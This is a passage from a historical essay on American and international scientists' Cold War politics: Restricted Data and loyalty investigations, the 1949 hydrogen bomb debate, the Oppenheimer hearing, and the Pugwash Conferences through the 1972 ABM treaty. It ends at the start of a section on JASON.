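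The scientists lost most on secrecy. The Act created a legal category, Restricted Data, that extended the Manhattan Project's controls on atomic information into peacetime. A jury could recommend death for anyone who passed on this data intending to injure the United States, a heavier penalty than those that had alarmed scientists at Oak Ridge. Congress had tightened the bill that spring as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and Drueding writes that opponents portrayed scientists who disliked the changes as potential spies. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington for the Association of Cambridge Scientists, told The Harvard Crimson, in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

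The Act also created a General Advisory Committee to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission. Truman appointed Oppenheimer and Fermi, who had backed the May–Johnson bill that younger scientists opposed, and the committee chose Oppenheimer as its chairman. Truman also appointed Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, but not Szilard.

### The federation loses ground

The federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its own account in *Our History*. *Our History* gives no further figures until 1969, when the annual budget was about \$7,000 and the office depended mostly on volunteers. Von Hippel dates the loss of influence much earlier than the membership figure would suggest, to the period after the 1946 Act passed, when public interest subsided and the scientists went back to research and teaching.

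The scientists' larger aim was international control of atomic energy, but they had little leverage to achieve it. The American government presented a plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the scientists campaigned for public support. But they could not influence the Soviet government by winning over the American public, and after a few years the negotiators declared a deadlock. Drueding describes international control as the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue. Oppenheimer and the federation both favoured it, so a quarrel among scientists cannot explain its failure.

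Loyalty investigations further damaged the movement. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's public education arm, fired its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee gave other reasons, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that its executives wanted to remove any possible Communist influence. Meanwhile, Willie Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, was meeting FBI agents every week at a coffee shop to brief them on the committee, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nine* of Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Herken believes that some scientists cooperated with the FBI to avoid coming under suspicion themselves.

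From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes had growing trouble getting security clearances. The best-known was Edward Condon, head of the National Bureau of Standards, whom the House Committee on Un-American Activities accused of associating with spies. The committee never proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. Some in the movement began writing memos telling colleagues to separate scientific fact from political opinion in public statements. In August 1949 the federation's *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported that the Senate had voted to require FBI investigations of all holders of Commission research fellowships. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had been at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and the FBI watched advocates of arms control even more closely.

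The FBI's inquiry into the federation found no sign that Communists dominated it or that its policies favoured them. *The Early FAS and the FBI*, the federation's later review of the files, says the wildest accusations came in letters from people outside the bureau. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the newsletter opposed the government on several points and asked whether the attorney general had considered listing the federation as subversive. The review also says the clearance system began to separate American scientists into two groups, one in universities and one in government laboratories, that differed in politics and seldom talked to each other. If so, the security system caused some of the later division among scientists.

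### Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez make the case for the Super

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Teller telephoned Oppenheimer to ask what he should do, and later recalled that Oppenheimer told him, "Keep your shirt on." *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, includes the exchange.

For years Teller had been interested in the hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. In the Super, an atomic bomb would create enough heat and pressure to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, apparently without limit. Nobody yet knew how to start the reaction. It seemed to need tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that the government would have to make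 in reactors.

On 6 October Wendell Latimer, the dean of chemistry at Berkeley, told Lawrence that the Soviets would probably try to overtake the United States by going straight for the Super. Lawrence and a colleague, Luis Alvarez, flew to Los Alamos that evening. Teller told them they could help most by persuading the Commission to build a heavy-water reactor that would make tritium. They were in Washington by 8 October and had lunch with McMahon two days later. McMahon, who had given the scientists their civilian commission, was now convinced that the Super might save the country.

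Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, argued mainly that if it was possible, Soviet physicists would build it, and the United States could not risk coming second. Teller also believed that scientists had a duty to find out what nature allowed, weapons included. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes a 1995 interview in which he said, "I am afraid of ignorance." A year later, Hans Bethe replied that he would have been happy to remain ignorant. Teller had tried to recruit him in October 1949, but Bethe declined because he thought the world would not be worth preserving after a war with such bombs, even for the winners.

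Oppenheimer had not yet taken a position. On 21 October he wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the advisory committee, that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work or could reach a target except by ox cart. He thought it "would be folly to oppose exploration of this weapon". He was worried because Congress and the military had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet bomb, and he blamed "two experienced promoters", Lawrence and Teller.

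### The committee's two opinions

The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October, after three days of meetings. Eight of its nine members attended, as Seaborg was in Sweden. None of the eight supported a high-priority programme to build the Super. But they supported other weapons work, and in the same report they asked the Commission to study ways of expanding production of fissionable material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

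Some of their reasons were technical. The only way to find out whether a design would work was to build the weapon and set it off, perhaps many times. Even so, they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. Their main objection was that the weapon could devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could aim it at a military target without killing everyone in the surrounding region.

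They disagreed on how firmly to renounce it. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed a majority opinion that the United States should never build the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did. They thought that American work on it would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets used one, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They also thought that by holding back, the country could put "some limitations on the totality of war" through its example.

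Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed a minority opinion that used stronger moral language but made a more conditional proposal. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because any country developing the weapon would have to test it and others could probably detect the test. They didn't say what should happen if the Soviets refused. Hewlett and Duncan presume that Fermi and Rabi would then have reluctantly favoured going ahead.

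The minority's plan suited a president under pressure from Congress better, because it gave him something to do and a way out if it failed. The majority asked him to trust that atomic bombs would be enough. Before leaving for Sweden, Seaborg wrote to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the programme. Hewlett and Duncan could not establish whether Oppenheimer showed the letter to the committee.

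### Truman decides

The committee's members agreed not to discuss their advice in public until the Commission approved. When Teller asked Fermi what had happened, Fermi would not tell him. McMahon told him, and said that the report made him sick. The Super's critics kept to official channels, while its supporters had spent the month visiting congressmen and generals. On 21 November McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word letter rejecting the committee's moral argument. He saw no difference in principle between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

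The five commissioners also disagreed. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two others advised Truman against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted him to approach the Soviets secretly about international control, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed. Strauss soon asked for the work to be given the highest priority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the secretary of defence that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. In January they added that they saw no need for a crash programme but wanted an immediate effort to find out whether the bomb was possible.

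Hewlett and Duncan judge that the scientists who opposed the Super on nontechnical grounds gave up their protection as technical advisers and exposed themselves to political attack. That judgment is hard on the committee, because the Commission had asked it whether the nation would use such a weapon and what its military value would be, and neither question is technical. Teller and Lawrence relied on guesses about Soviet intentions, which were no more technical than the committee's ethical objections, but nobody attacked them for it.

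Almost all of this took place in secret, so the federation could not take part. Senator Johnson, the sponsor of the 1945 bill, revealed the Super in a television broadcast on 1 November while complaining about scientists leaking secrets. Newspapers did not notice for more than two weeks. By mid-January the argument was on the front page of the New York Times.

On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to proceed with the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal, who attended the meeting and still had objections, recorded that it lasted only a few minutes. By his account, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. Truman announced publicly only that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

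A united scientific community might have held Dean's vote and slowed the decision, but it probably would not have changed it. In early October, before the advisory committee had met, Truman told Strauss through an aide to bring the matter to the White House quickly. The Joint Chiefs and the congressional committee on atomic energy were also pressing Truman to proceed. Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez mattered more at the start. They brought a specific project to politicians who were looking for one, and their reputations made it difficult to dismiss the Super as a layman's fantasy.

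Four days after the announcement, Bethe and eleven other physicists issued a public statement at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York. They wrote that no nation had the right to use such a bomb, however righteous its cause, and that the only justification for developing it was to prevent its use. They asked the United States to promise never to use it first, but did not ask Truman to reverse his decision. The government made no such promise, and Bethe later worked on the bomb at Los Alamos.

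The design Teller was promoting in 1949 did not work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had a new idea that made the bomb practical, and the United States tested one in 1952. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one too, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory that Teller and Lawrence founded at Livermore in California, came to think the committee's advice had been basically correct and explained why in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975).

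### The Oppenheimer hearing

Livermore itself grew out of a dispute between Teller and Lawrence, who wanted a second weapons laboratory, and the General Advisory Committee, which thought it would waste scarce scientists. Teller and Lawrence blamed Oppenheimer for the delay, which ended when the Commission gave way in mid-1952. According to The New York Review of Books, the dispute helped convince Lawrence that Oppenheimer should not be trusted with nuclear policy. That spring, Teller had told FBI agents that Oppenheimer had held back work on the hydrogen bomb and that he wanted Oppenheimer off the committee. The complaint went into Oppenheimer's security file, where others could later read it as evidence of disloyalty rather than bad judgement.

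In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" working for the Soviets. The letter contained no new facts, but the standards for clearance had become much stricter, and President Eisenhower wanted to forestall an attack by Senator Joseph McCarthy. Eisenhower ordered Oppenheimer's clearance suspended. Strauss was by then chairman of the Commission, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, signed the letter of charges that December. Nichols had advised Groves in 1945 on keeping politically active scientists within proper channels.

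Most of the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives whom the government had known about when it chose Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos. The last charge was new and alleged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision to develop it, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. The Commission could judge a person's character, associations and loyalty, but not advice about a weapon, so the charge depended on his motives. Sincere technical doubts would not count against him, but concealing his reasons or quietly discouraging recruits could be a sign of disloyalty.

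The three-member board that heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954 was not a court, and it did not give him a fair hearing. His lawyers could not see confidential material, Christopher Klein writes for History.com. The FBI had tapped his telephones and apparently had an informant at his institute in Princeton, according to Herken's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*. The Commission's lawyer surprised him with old documents, including Seaborg's letter.

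Teller testified on 28 April that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal. But he had found many of Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Asked whether clearing him would endanger security, Teller said that if the question was about Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant clearance. He was treating a policy disagreement as a reason to withhold clearance, which was what the last charge required.

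The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its majority thought that the hydrogen bomb would have advanced faster with his enthusiastic support, and that his conduct over it was disturbing enough to raise a doubt about him. The Commission upheld the result four to one. Most of its majority cited defects in his character, including a false story he had told security officers during the war, and his associations, and said they were not judging his advice on the bomb. Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the Commission, dissented.

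Oppenheimer never advised the government on weapons again, although President Johnson gave him the Commission's Enrico Fermi Award in 1963. Teller kept his access to officials and later directed Livermore, but many physicists stopped speaking to him. An old friend refused to shake his hand at Los Alamos that summer.

In December 2022 the secretary of energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Commission's 1954 decision on the grounds that the process had been unfair and had broken the Commission's own rules. She did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance in 1954 or whether he had been right about the hydrogen bomb.

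### Damage from the quarrel and damage from the security system

The disagreement among scientists explains some of what happened to Oppenheimer. He had already lost Lawrence's trust over it, and it gave his enemies their last charge and their most damaging witness, Teller. But Borden, Strauss, Nichols and the FBI's agents controlled the files, the clearance and the choice of board, and none of them was a scientist arguing the technical question. Oppenheimer lost even though Bethe, Rabi, Fermi and Conant testified for him, as did Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war and told the board that nobody should lose a clearance for holding strong opinions. The Commission could have given the same reasons for its decision without Teller's testimony.

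The security system also harmed people who had taken no part in the hydrogen bomb debate. The biochemist John Edsall recalled in *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab* that thousands of biomedical scientists at their annual meeting in April 1954 heard that respected colleagues were having trouble with their Public Health Service grants. The grants were for unclassified work that had nothing to do with weapons. Condon's troubles began in 1947, two years before the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, and the federation was already declining by then.

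Scientists who had opposed the Super were soon back in favour. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. Bridger describes how Rabi and Bethe used their new positions to press Eisenhower for a ban on nuclear tests. Oppenheimer still had no clearance and could not join them.

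## Pugwash: dialogue between rival blocs and its internal disputes, 1955–1995

American scientists had argued about the hydrogen bomb almost entirely among themselves. By the mid-1950s both superpowers were building such weapons, but scientists in the two blocs had hardly any way to discuss them with each other. From 1957, they could do so at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, named after a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The conferences became the best-known example of Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states.

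### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement to a packed hall in London. Nine of its eleven signatories were Nobel laureates, including Einstein, who had signed it shortly before he died that April. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the signatories thought that the hydrogen bomb threatened the whole human race and that fallout from tests was already dangerous. They appealed to governments to settle their differences peacefully, and to scientists to "assemble in conference" and discuss the danger.

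The signatories disagreed about much else. Russell was a staunch anti-communist, while the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had added the call for a conference, was openly a communist. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto urged governments to give up war, but it also welcomed any agreement between East and West as "to the good in so far as it tends to diminish tension". This allowed both people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and those who only wanted to limit them to support it.

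Russell organised the conference with the physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944. They planned to hold it in New Delhi in January 1957, until the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. Cyrus Eaton, a rich Ohio industrialist, had offered to pay for everything if they met at his lodge in Pugwash, the village where he was born. They had turned him down earlier, but now they accepted.

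Twenty-two people from ten countries met there in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union. Accounts usually call them all scientists, though one was a Harvard law professor. They called for an end to the arms race and a suspension of bomb tests. A twenty-third person, the left-wing Australian physicist Eric Burhop, helped organise the meeting and took part. He agreed with Russell and Rotblat that he would not count as an official participant, so that the group would look closer to the political centre.

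### Rules for people who disagreed

That December a Continuing Committee formed to run further conferences. Its five members were Russell, Rotblat, Powell, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report. The committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Pugwash had no formal membership. Anyone who attended a conference became known as a Pugwashite but had no right to a second invitation.

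Participants followed the Chatham House rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The committee sent the proceedings to past participants and heads of government but kept them from the press, a policy it called "private but not secret". It also set aside small rooms for unplanned talks and organised banquets, concerts and picnics for the evenings.

Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", in Rotblat's words. This was probably the most useful rule for holding together people who disagreed about weapons. A government adviser could explore an idea his government had rejected without committing it to anything, and a critic of nuclear weapons could sit beside him without endorsing his work. The committee deliberately invited Westerners from both left and right, including some with official connections. John Cockcroft of Britain's Atomic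 Energy Authority and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant, both attended. By 1967 some 430 scientists had been to at least one conference.

The rule was partly a fiction for the Soviet participants. Their government chose them, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards, and a KGB translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, attended the meetings. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main study of Pugwash in the Soviet Union, notes that Soviet scientists had little freedom to criticise their government but could reach its leaders fairly easily, whereas Western scientists could speak freely but many officials distrusted them.

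Pugwash's leaders often claimed that scientists shared a common language and could set national loyalties aside. Kraft and Sachse call both claims "myths". In practice participants argued along national lines, especially during crises. Kraft and Sachse think the claims still gave people a reason to attend and to return after a bad meeting. That seems right, since Americans and Russians with no national loyalties would have been of little use as go-betweens.

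### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton wanted to be an active patron. Since 1955 he had been inviting academics, diplomats and newspapermen to his lodge to discuss world problems, and he saw the scientists' conference as another in the series. He hoped that humanists, business people and other prominent figures would join the scientists in pressing for friendship with the Soviet Union. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes Eaton's belief that personal contact and the appeal of American houses, food and cars would gradually soften Soviet communism.

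Eaton often expressed his views in public. On national television in May 1958, he compared the FBI and other American investigators unfavourably with Hitler's secret police. He later called for the dismissal of the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and for the recognition of communist China. When Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations in September 1959, Eaton sent the Continuing Committee a telegram urging it to endorse the plan at once. Rabinowitch replied that the conferences could bring together scientists from both blocs only if they avoided publicly taking sides.

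The conferences depended heavily on Eaton's help. He alone paid for the first two, and he gave \$10,000 of the roughly \$24,000 that the organisers raised for the third, in Austria. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff typed nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference, often working through the night. His office also sent a questionnaire about the future of Pugwash to 35,000 scientists around the world. In the summer of 1959 the committee organised the conference at Baden, near Vienna, without his help, and Rotblat later blamed poor organisation for its weak results. The scientists returned to Eaton's lodge that August.

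By 1960 the American organisers thought Eaton's friendship with Khrushchev was hurting them more than his money helped. In May Khrushchev abandoned a summit with the Western leaders in Paris, then delayed his departure to chat with Eaton and his wife beside the plane for twenty minutes, in front of press cameras. In July Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize. American scientists feared that people at home would take them for communist sympathisers too. The Ford Foundation had recently refused to fund Pugwash because it thought the organisation too political and because Eaton seemed to be paying already.

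The Americans also wanted to protect their chance of winning their government's support. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was likely to become John F. Kennedy's science adviser if Kennedy won the 1960 presidential election. He told the Continuing Committee in September that the Americans had been working for this support for two years and that it now seemed possible. He wanted as little publicity as they could manage without looking secretive.

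The Soviet members thought the Americans were overreacting. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, pointed out that the conferences would not have existed without Eaton, and thought a good press officer could correct any false impressions. Powell wanted to avoid a formal break. But several Americans had already withdrawn from a conference planned for Moscow because they were afraid to be seen there during the election campaign. Rotblat had to postpone it. Topchiev needed the Americans to attend for Pugwash to reach anyone in Washington, so he accepted strict limits on publicity.

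The break with Eaton came a few days later, after a news agency quoted him as saying that the next session of his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor set their agenda. From then on, he could attend only as a guest, and they would not accept his support.

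Pugwash lost the office that had run its conferences. The committee had already decided to replace Royon with Pavlichenko, the KGB translator, even though its members worried about seeming too close to Moscow. The American group continued to have money problems, and in 1967, seven years after the public letter, one of its fundraisers asked Eaton for \$10,000.

Sachse argues that Pugwash gained access to Washington and could have done so only on the terms the Americans had demanded. The Moscow conference took place in November 1960, just after Kennedy's victory. There, Wiesner and Walt Rostow, who both became Kennedy advisers, made the first contact between the incoming administration and the Soviet government. Later meetings brought more of Kennedy's advisers together with Soviet scientists, and Sachse credits these contacts with helping to sustain the negotiations that led to the 1963 treaty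 banning most nuclear tests.

Kennedy's election probably did more for Pugwash than the letter about Eaton. Wiesner had attended the second conference in 1958, which Eaton paid for, and then told the White House's science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. Eaton also went to Moscow, where the publicity rules and Soviet press censorship kept him quiet. The letter also failed to satisfy anti-communists. Despite the public break, Senator Thomas Dodd published a report in 1961 that treated Eaton and the scientists as one group. It portrayed the conferences as Soviet propaganda and devoted twelve pages to Eaton.

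### Arms control against disarmament

The quarrel with Eaton was also about Pugwash's purpose. Supporters of disarmament wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while supporters of arms control expected governments to keep them for a long time and tried to limit their numbers and make war less likely. The third conference's Vienna Declaration of 1958 called for an end to war and the nuclear arms race, but it said reductions in weapons would have to wait for mutual trust, which did not yet exist. Most Western participants therefore regarded Khrushchev's call for complete disarmament as unrealistic, and many Western officials thought it was propaganda.

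In a letter to Rotblat in May 1959, Rabinowitch explained why the two aims called for different methods. Pugwash could rouse scientists and public opinion without caring whether officials thought it respectable. To carry ideas between governments, which he thought more important, it needed "the trust of the 'establishments'". For private meetings he wanted people such as a former director of British naval intelligence and a strategist from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military. He could do without the "Powells, Paulings, or even Harrison Browns". Powell sat on the Continuing Committee with him, and Brown would sign the letter about Eaton the following year, so the disagreement was among Pugwash's own leaders.

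Replies to the questionnaire from Eaton's office showed a similar difference between East and West. Most of the Western scientists who replied wanted small meetings on particular problems. The great majority of Soviet scientists preferred large, open meetings that would influence public opinion, which their government also wanted Pugwash to do. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the survey in the Soviet Union, where 83 per cent replied, compared with 20 per cent in the West.

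Rotblat was curious about the low Western response and wrote again to the British scientists who had not answered. In that second survey, 48 per cent favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and the rest were indifferent. Paul Rubinson, who tells this story in a chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), thinks Rotblat was too pleased with the figures, since they also show some unease about mixing science with politics.

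In practice the supporters of arms control prevailed. A test ban suited them because governments disagreed about whether they could detect secret tests, and scientists could help settle that question. Nine of the first eleven conferences dealt with some aspect of a ban. Rubinson judges that American Pugwash scientists had more political influence around the time of the 1963 treaty than at any other point in the Cold War. Wiesner later wrote that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important to his work for the ban as Kennedy's adviser.

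Russell preferred public protest. In 1960 he left the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British protest movement he had helped to lead, because he wanted more confrontation. He formed the Committee of 100, whose members broke the law nonviolently to oppose nuclear weapons. He also gradually withdrew from Pugwash, leaving Rotblat to run it. Rabinowitch told a colleague that the conferences had become "much too tame" for Russell.

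This parting was much quieter than the one with Eaton. Russell did not denounce Pugwash or set up a rival conference, and each side could use the method it preferred. But his name still caused trouble. In 1967 the MIT scientist Alexander Rich complained that Russell's mock trial of President Lyndon Johnson over the Vietnam War was making it harder to get letters of recommendation from influential Americans, including senators.

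### Vietnam and Czechoslovakia

By then the American group had lost much of its access. In September 1964 Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty cabled the White House from a conference in Czechoslovakia to ask for a message of greeting from Johnson. Kennedy had sent such messages, and Johnson had sent one earlier that year. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. A State Department official had warned Bundy that a greeting might bring criticism from Congress in an election year.

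Rubinson finds little evidence that such critics posed any real danger to Johnson, who won the election by a landslide. But Johnson feared Dodd and disliked scientists advising him on foreign policy. A split inside Pugwash therefore does not explain why it lost influence in Washington. Its opposition to the war does not explain the initial loss either, because the White House had turned away before most of the protest began.

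Conference statements became more critical of the Vietnam War as it grew. The Soviet delegations predictably attacked American policy, but so did many Western scientists. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Doty condemned both powers in a report for damaging efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia," he wrote. A statement from the eighteenth conference, in Nice, called a complete American withdrawal from Vietnam necessary for peace.

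Neither the Vietnam War nor the invasion of Czechoslovakia seems to have split Pugwash. Western scientists who opposed the war did not disagree with their Soviet colleagues about it. The invasion was more awkward, but Western participants had always known that the Soviet scientists could not speak freely. Vietnam caused much more bitterness among American physicists at home, who fell out over JASON, a group of academics who advised the Pentagon.

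The war also produced the clearest case of a government using Pugwash contacts to pass messages. After a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, two Frenchmen agreed to carry a proposal to North Vietnam. Herbert Marcovitch was a biologist active in Pugwash, and Raymond Aubrac was an old friend of the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. They saw Ho and his prime minister in Hanoi that July, and Kissinger relayed messages between the Frenchmen and Washington. American officials code-named the channel PENNSYLVANIA and used it to offer to stop the bombing if this would lead promptly to productive talks.

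In August, American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily just as the two men were due to return, and North Vietnam refused them visas. The exchange ended in October without talks. PENNSYLVANIA shows that even an administration that kept Pugwash at a distance would use its contacts when they were convenient. But the channel depended more on Aubrac's friendship with Ho than on anything the conferences had discussed.

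### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best case for Pugwash's influence on policy is the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which are designed to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Each country could defend two areas, its capital and one launch site for long-range missiles. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one area each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

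American scientists who favoured restricting missile defences made two arguments. The first was that if one country built a defence, the other's cheapest response would be to add warheads until it had enough to get through, so both would spend more and be no safer. The second was that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. A country that struck first would destroy many of its enemy's missiles on the ground, and its defences would then have to stop only the few that were left. If both sides understood this, each would be tempted to strike first.

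Evangelista argues that these ideas passed from American scientists to Soviet scientists, and from them to Soviet leaders. There is good evidence for the first step. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American view, but later that year he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal discussions in between. Some of the most useful talks took place outside the main conferences, for example in a Soviet-American study group on disarmament, but the participants knew each other through Pugwash.

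Soviet scientists could also have read the argument in American journals, and a few seem to have reached the same conclusion through their own reading and thinking. But American authors usually wrote about what was good for the United States. In private meetings, they could explain to people who had come to trust them why limits would help the Soviet Union too, and they could try again if the first attempt failed. The argument would have been unfamiliar to many Soviet listeners because their armed forces still planned to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming.

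The evidence that Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders is weaker. Evangelista shows that they had the opportunity, since Pugwash participants, or their superiors in the Academy of Sciences, had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and to members of the government's commission on arms control. The leaders also followed the conferences, and took notice in 1967 when a prominent Soviet scientist argued at a conference for limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against it. Officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. However, very little evidence survives of scientists making the case directly to Brezhnev or his colleagues. Soviet decisions were so secret that this gap proves little either way.

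As evidence for the last step, Evangelista points out that Soviet officials began to justify limits in the same terms as the American scientists, in private as well as in public. The officials must at least have understood the argument. But negotiators often adopt the other side's language to show they are willing to make a deal, and Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials.

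The main objection is that Soviet leaders already had reasons to agree. They wanted an arms control agreement with Washington to improve relations, and their own missile defences were not working well. If they had decided that no such system would ever work, they gave up almost nothing by signing, and the scientists' advice made little difference. Evangelista replies that some Soviet officials were still optimistic about missile defence, and that a general wish for better relations would not alone have made them abandon it. The surviving evidence does not show how optimistic the leaders themselves were.

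Pugwash very probably changed the minds of some influential Soviet scientists, who probably made their leaders more willing to accept limits. It is much less certain that the leaders would have refused limits without them. A protest march in London or New York could hardly have had this effect. Evangelista's argument depends on private access to scientists who could reach the people in power, the kind of access Rabinowitch had wanted in 1959.

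The treaty had a modest direct effect on the arms race, since the number of Soviet warheads kept rising after 1972. It mattered more because it was part of the first agreement between the two countries to limit their nuclear arsenals and made later negotiations easier.

### The Nobel Peace Prize and the people left out

Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, after two unsuccessful nominations for Pugwash in the 1960s. The Nobel Committee cited their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics and eventually to eliminate them. The award is good evidence of reputation, but it came after the Cold War had ended and honoured Pugwash's efforts, so it does not establish that those efforts changed any government's policy.

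Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, treat the prize, along with praise from Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, as a sign that politicians valued the conferences. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. This conclusion is surprising because Pugwash had given up publicity in order to reach officials. It is partly explained by the leaders' preference for handling sensitive matters in person or by telephone, which left historians little evidence.

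Pugwash kept some of its most famous supporters at a distance. Kraft and Sachse write that the Continuing Committee came to regard Russell, Leo Szilard and the chemist Linus Pauling as troublesome in the early 1960s, and all three became less involved. Pauling had signed the Manifesto and organised a huge petition against nuclear tests. In 1960 he was in trouble with Dodd's Senate subcommittee because he would not name the people who had helped him collect signatures. Wiesner thought Pauling had better stay away from Moscow. Western scientists who said they were independent of governments would not publicly defend him against the inquiry, and the committee turned down Topchiev's request for a message of support.

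Pauling succeeded without the conferences, winning the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, more than thirty years before Pugwash did. His campaign and Russell's helped make nuclear tests unpopular while Wiesner and others worked on how to detect them, and both efforts probably contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. If so, keeping the campaigners out of the conferences hurt them more than it hurt their cause.

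Pugwash also turned away outside groups. When Eaton suggested a joint conference of scientists, philosophers, historians and theologians, the committee offered only to exchange a few delegates with a humanist organisation. Very few women took part in the 1950s and 1960s. Governments excluded other people without asking the committee. In 1958 the French scientist Michel Magat waited so long for an American visa that he missed a conference on radiation in Vermont, and he warned Rabinowitch that the same could happen to participants if Pugwash met in the United States.

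Pugwash still faced suspicion after it became respectable, including a new kind that came with its respectability. In the early 1960s the British Foreign Office decided the conferences were useful and then tried to influence who attended and what they said. In 1963 it asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at a conference in Yugoslavia. Some Europeans on the left suspected the CIA of controlling the American group. Rubinson calls that accusation false but writes that the group worried about it much more than about the charge of communist sympathies.

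The need for official trust also affected what Pugwash could usefully say. Rubinson has argued elsewhere that scientists, including those at Pugwash, helped preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and make a complete test ban unattainable. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so both countries could keep developing new warheads. The case against missile defence has a similar limit, because it rests on the assumption that peace depends on each side remaining able to destroy the other. People who hoped to abolish nuclear weapons could accept this as a temporary measure, but to persuade a defence ministry they had to argue as though the weapons would stay.

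## Physicists divide over the Vietnam War, 1966–1973

Many of the American physicists who fell out over Vietnam agreed that the war was a mistake but disagreed about whether people who thought so could go on advising the Pentagon. The quarrel centred on JASON, a group of academic physicists who spent part of each summer on secret studies for the Department of Defense. Bridger reports that one member anonymously told the journal *Science* in 1973 that ninety per cent of the group were doves.

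### JASON and the electronic barrier

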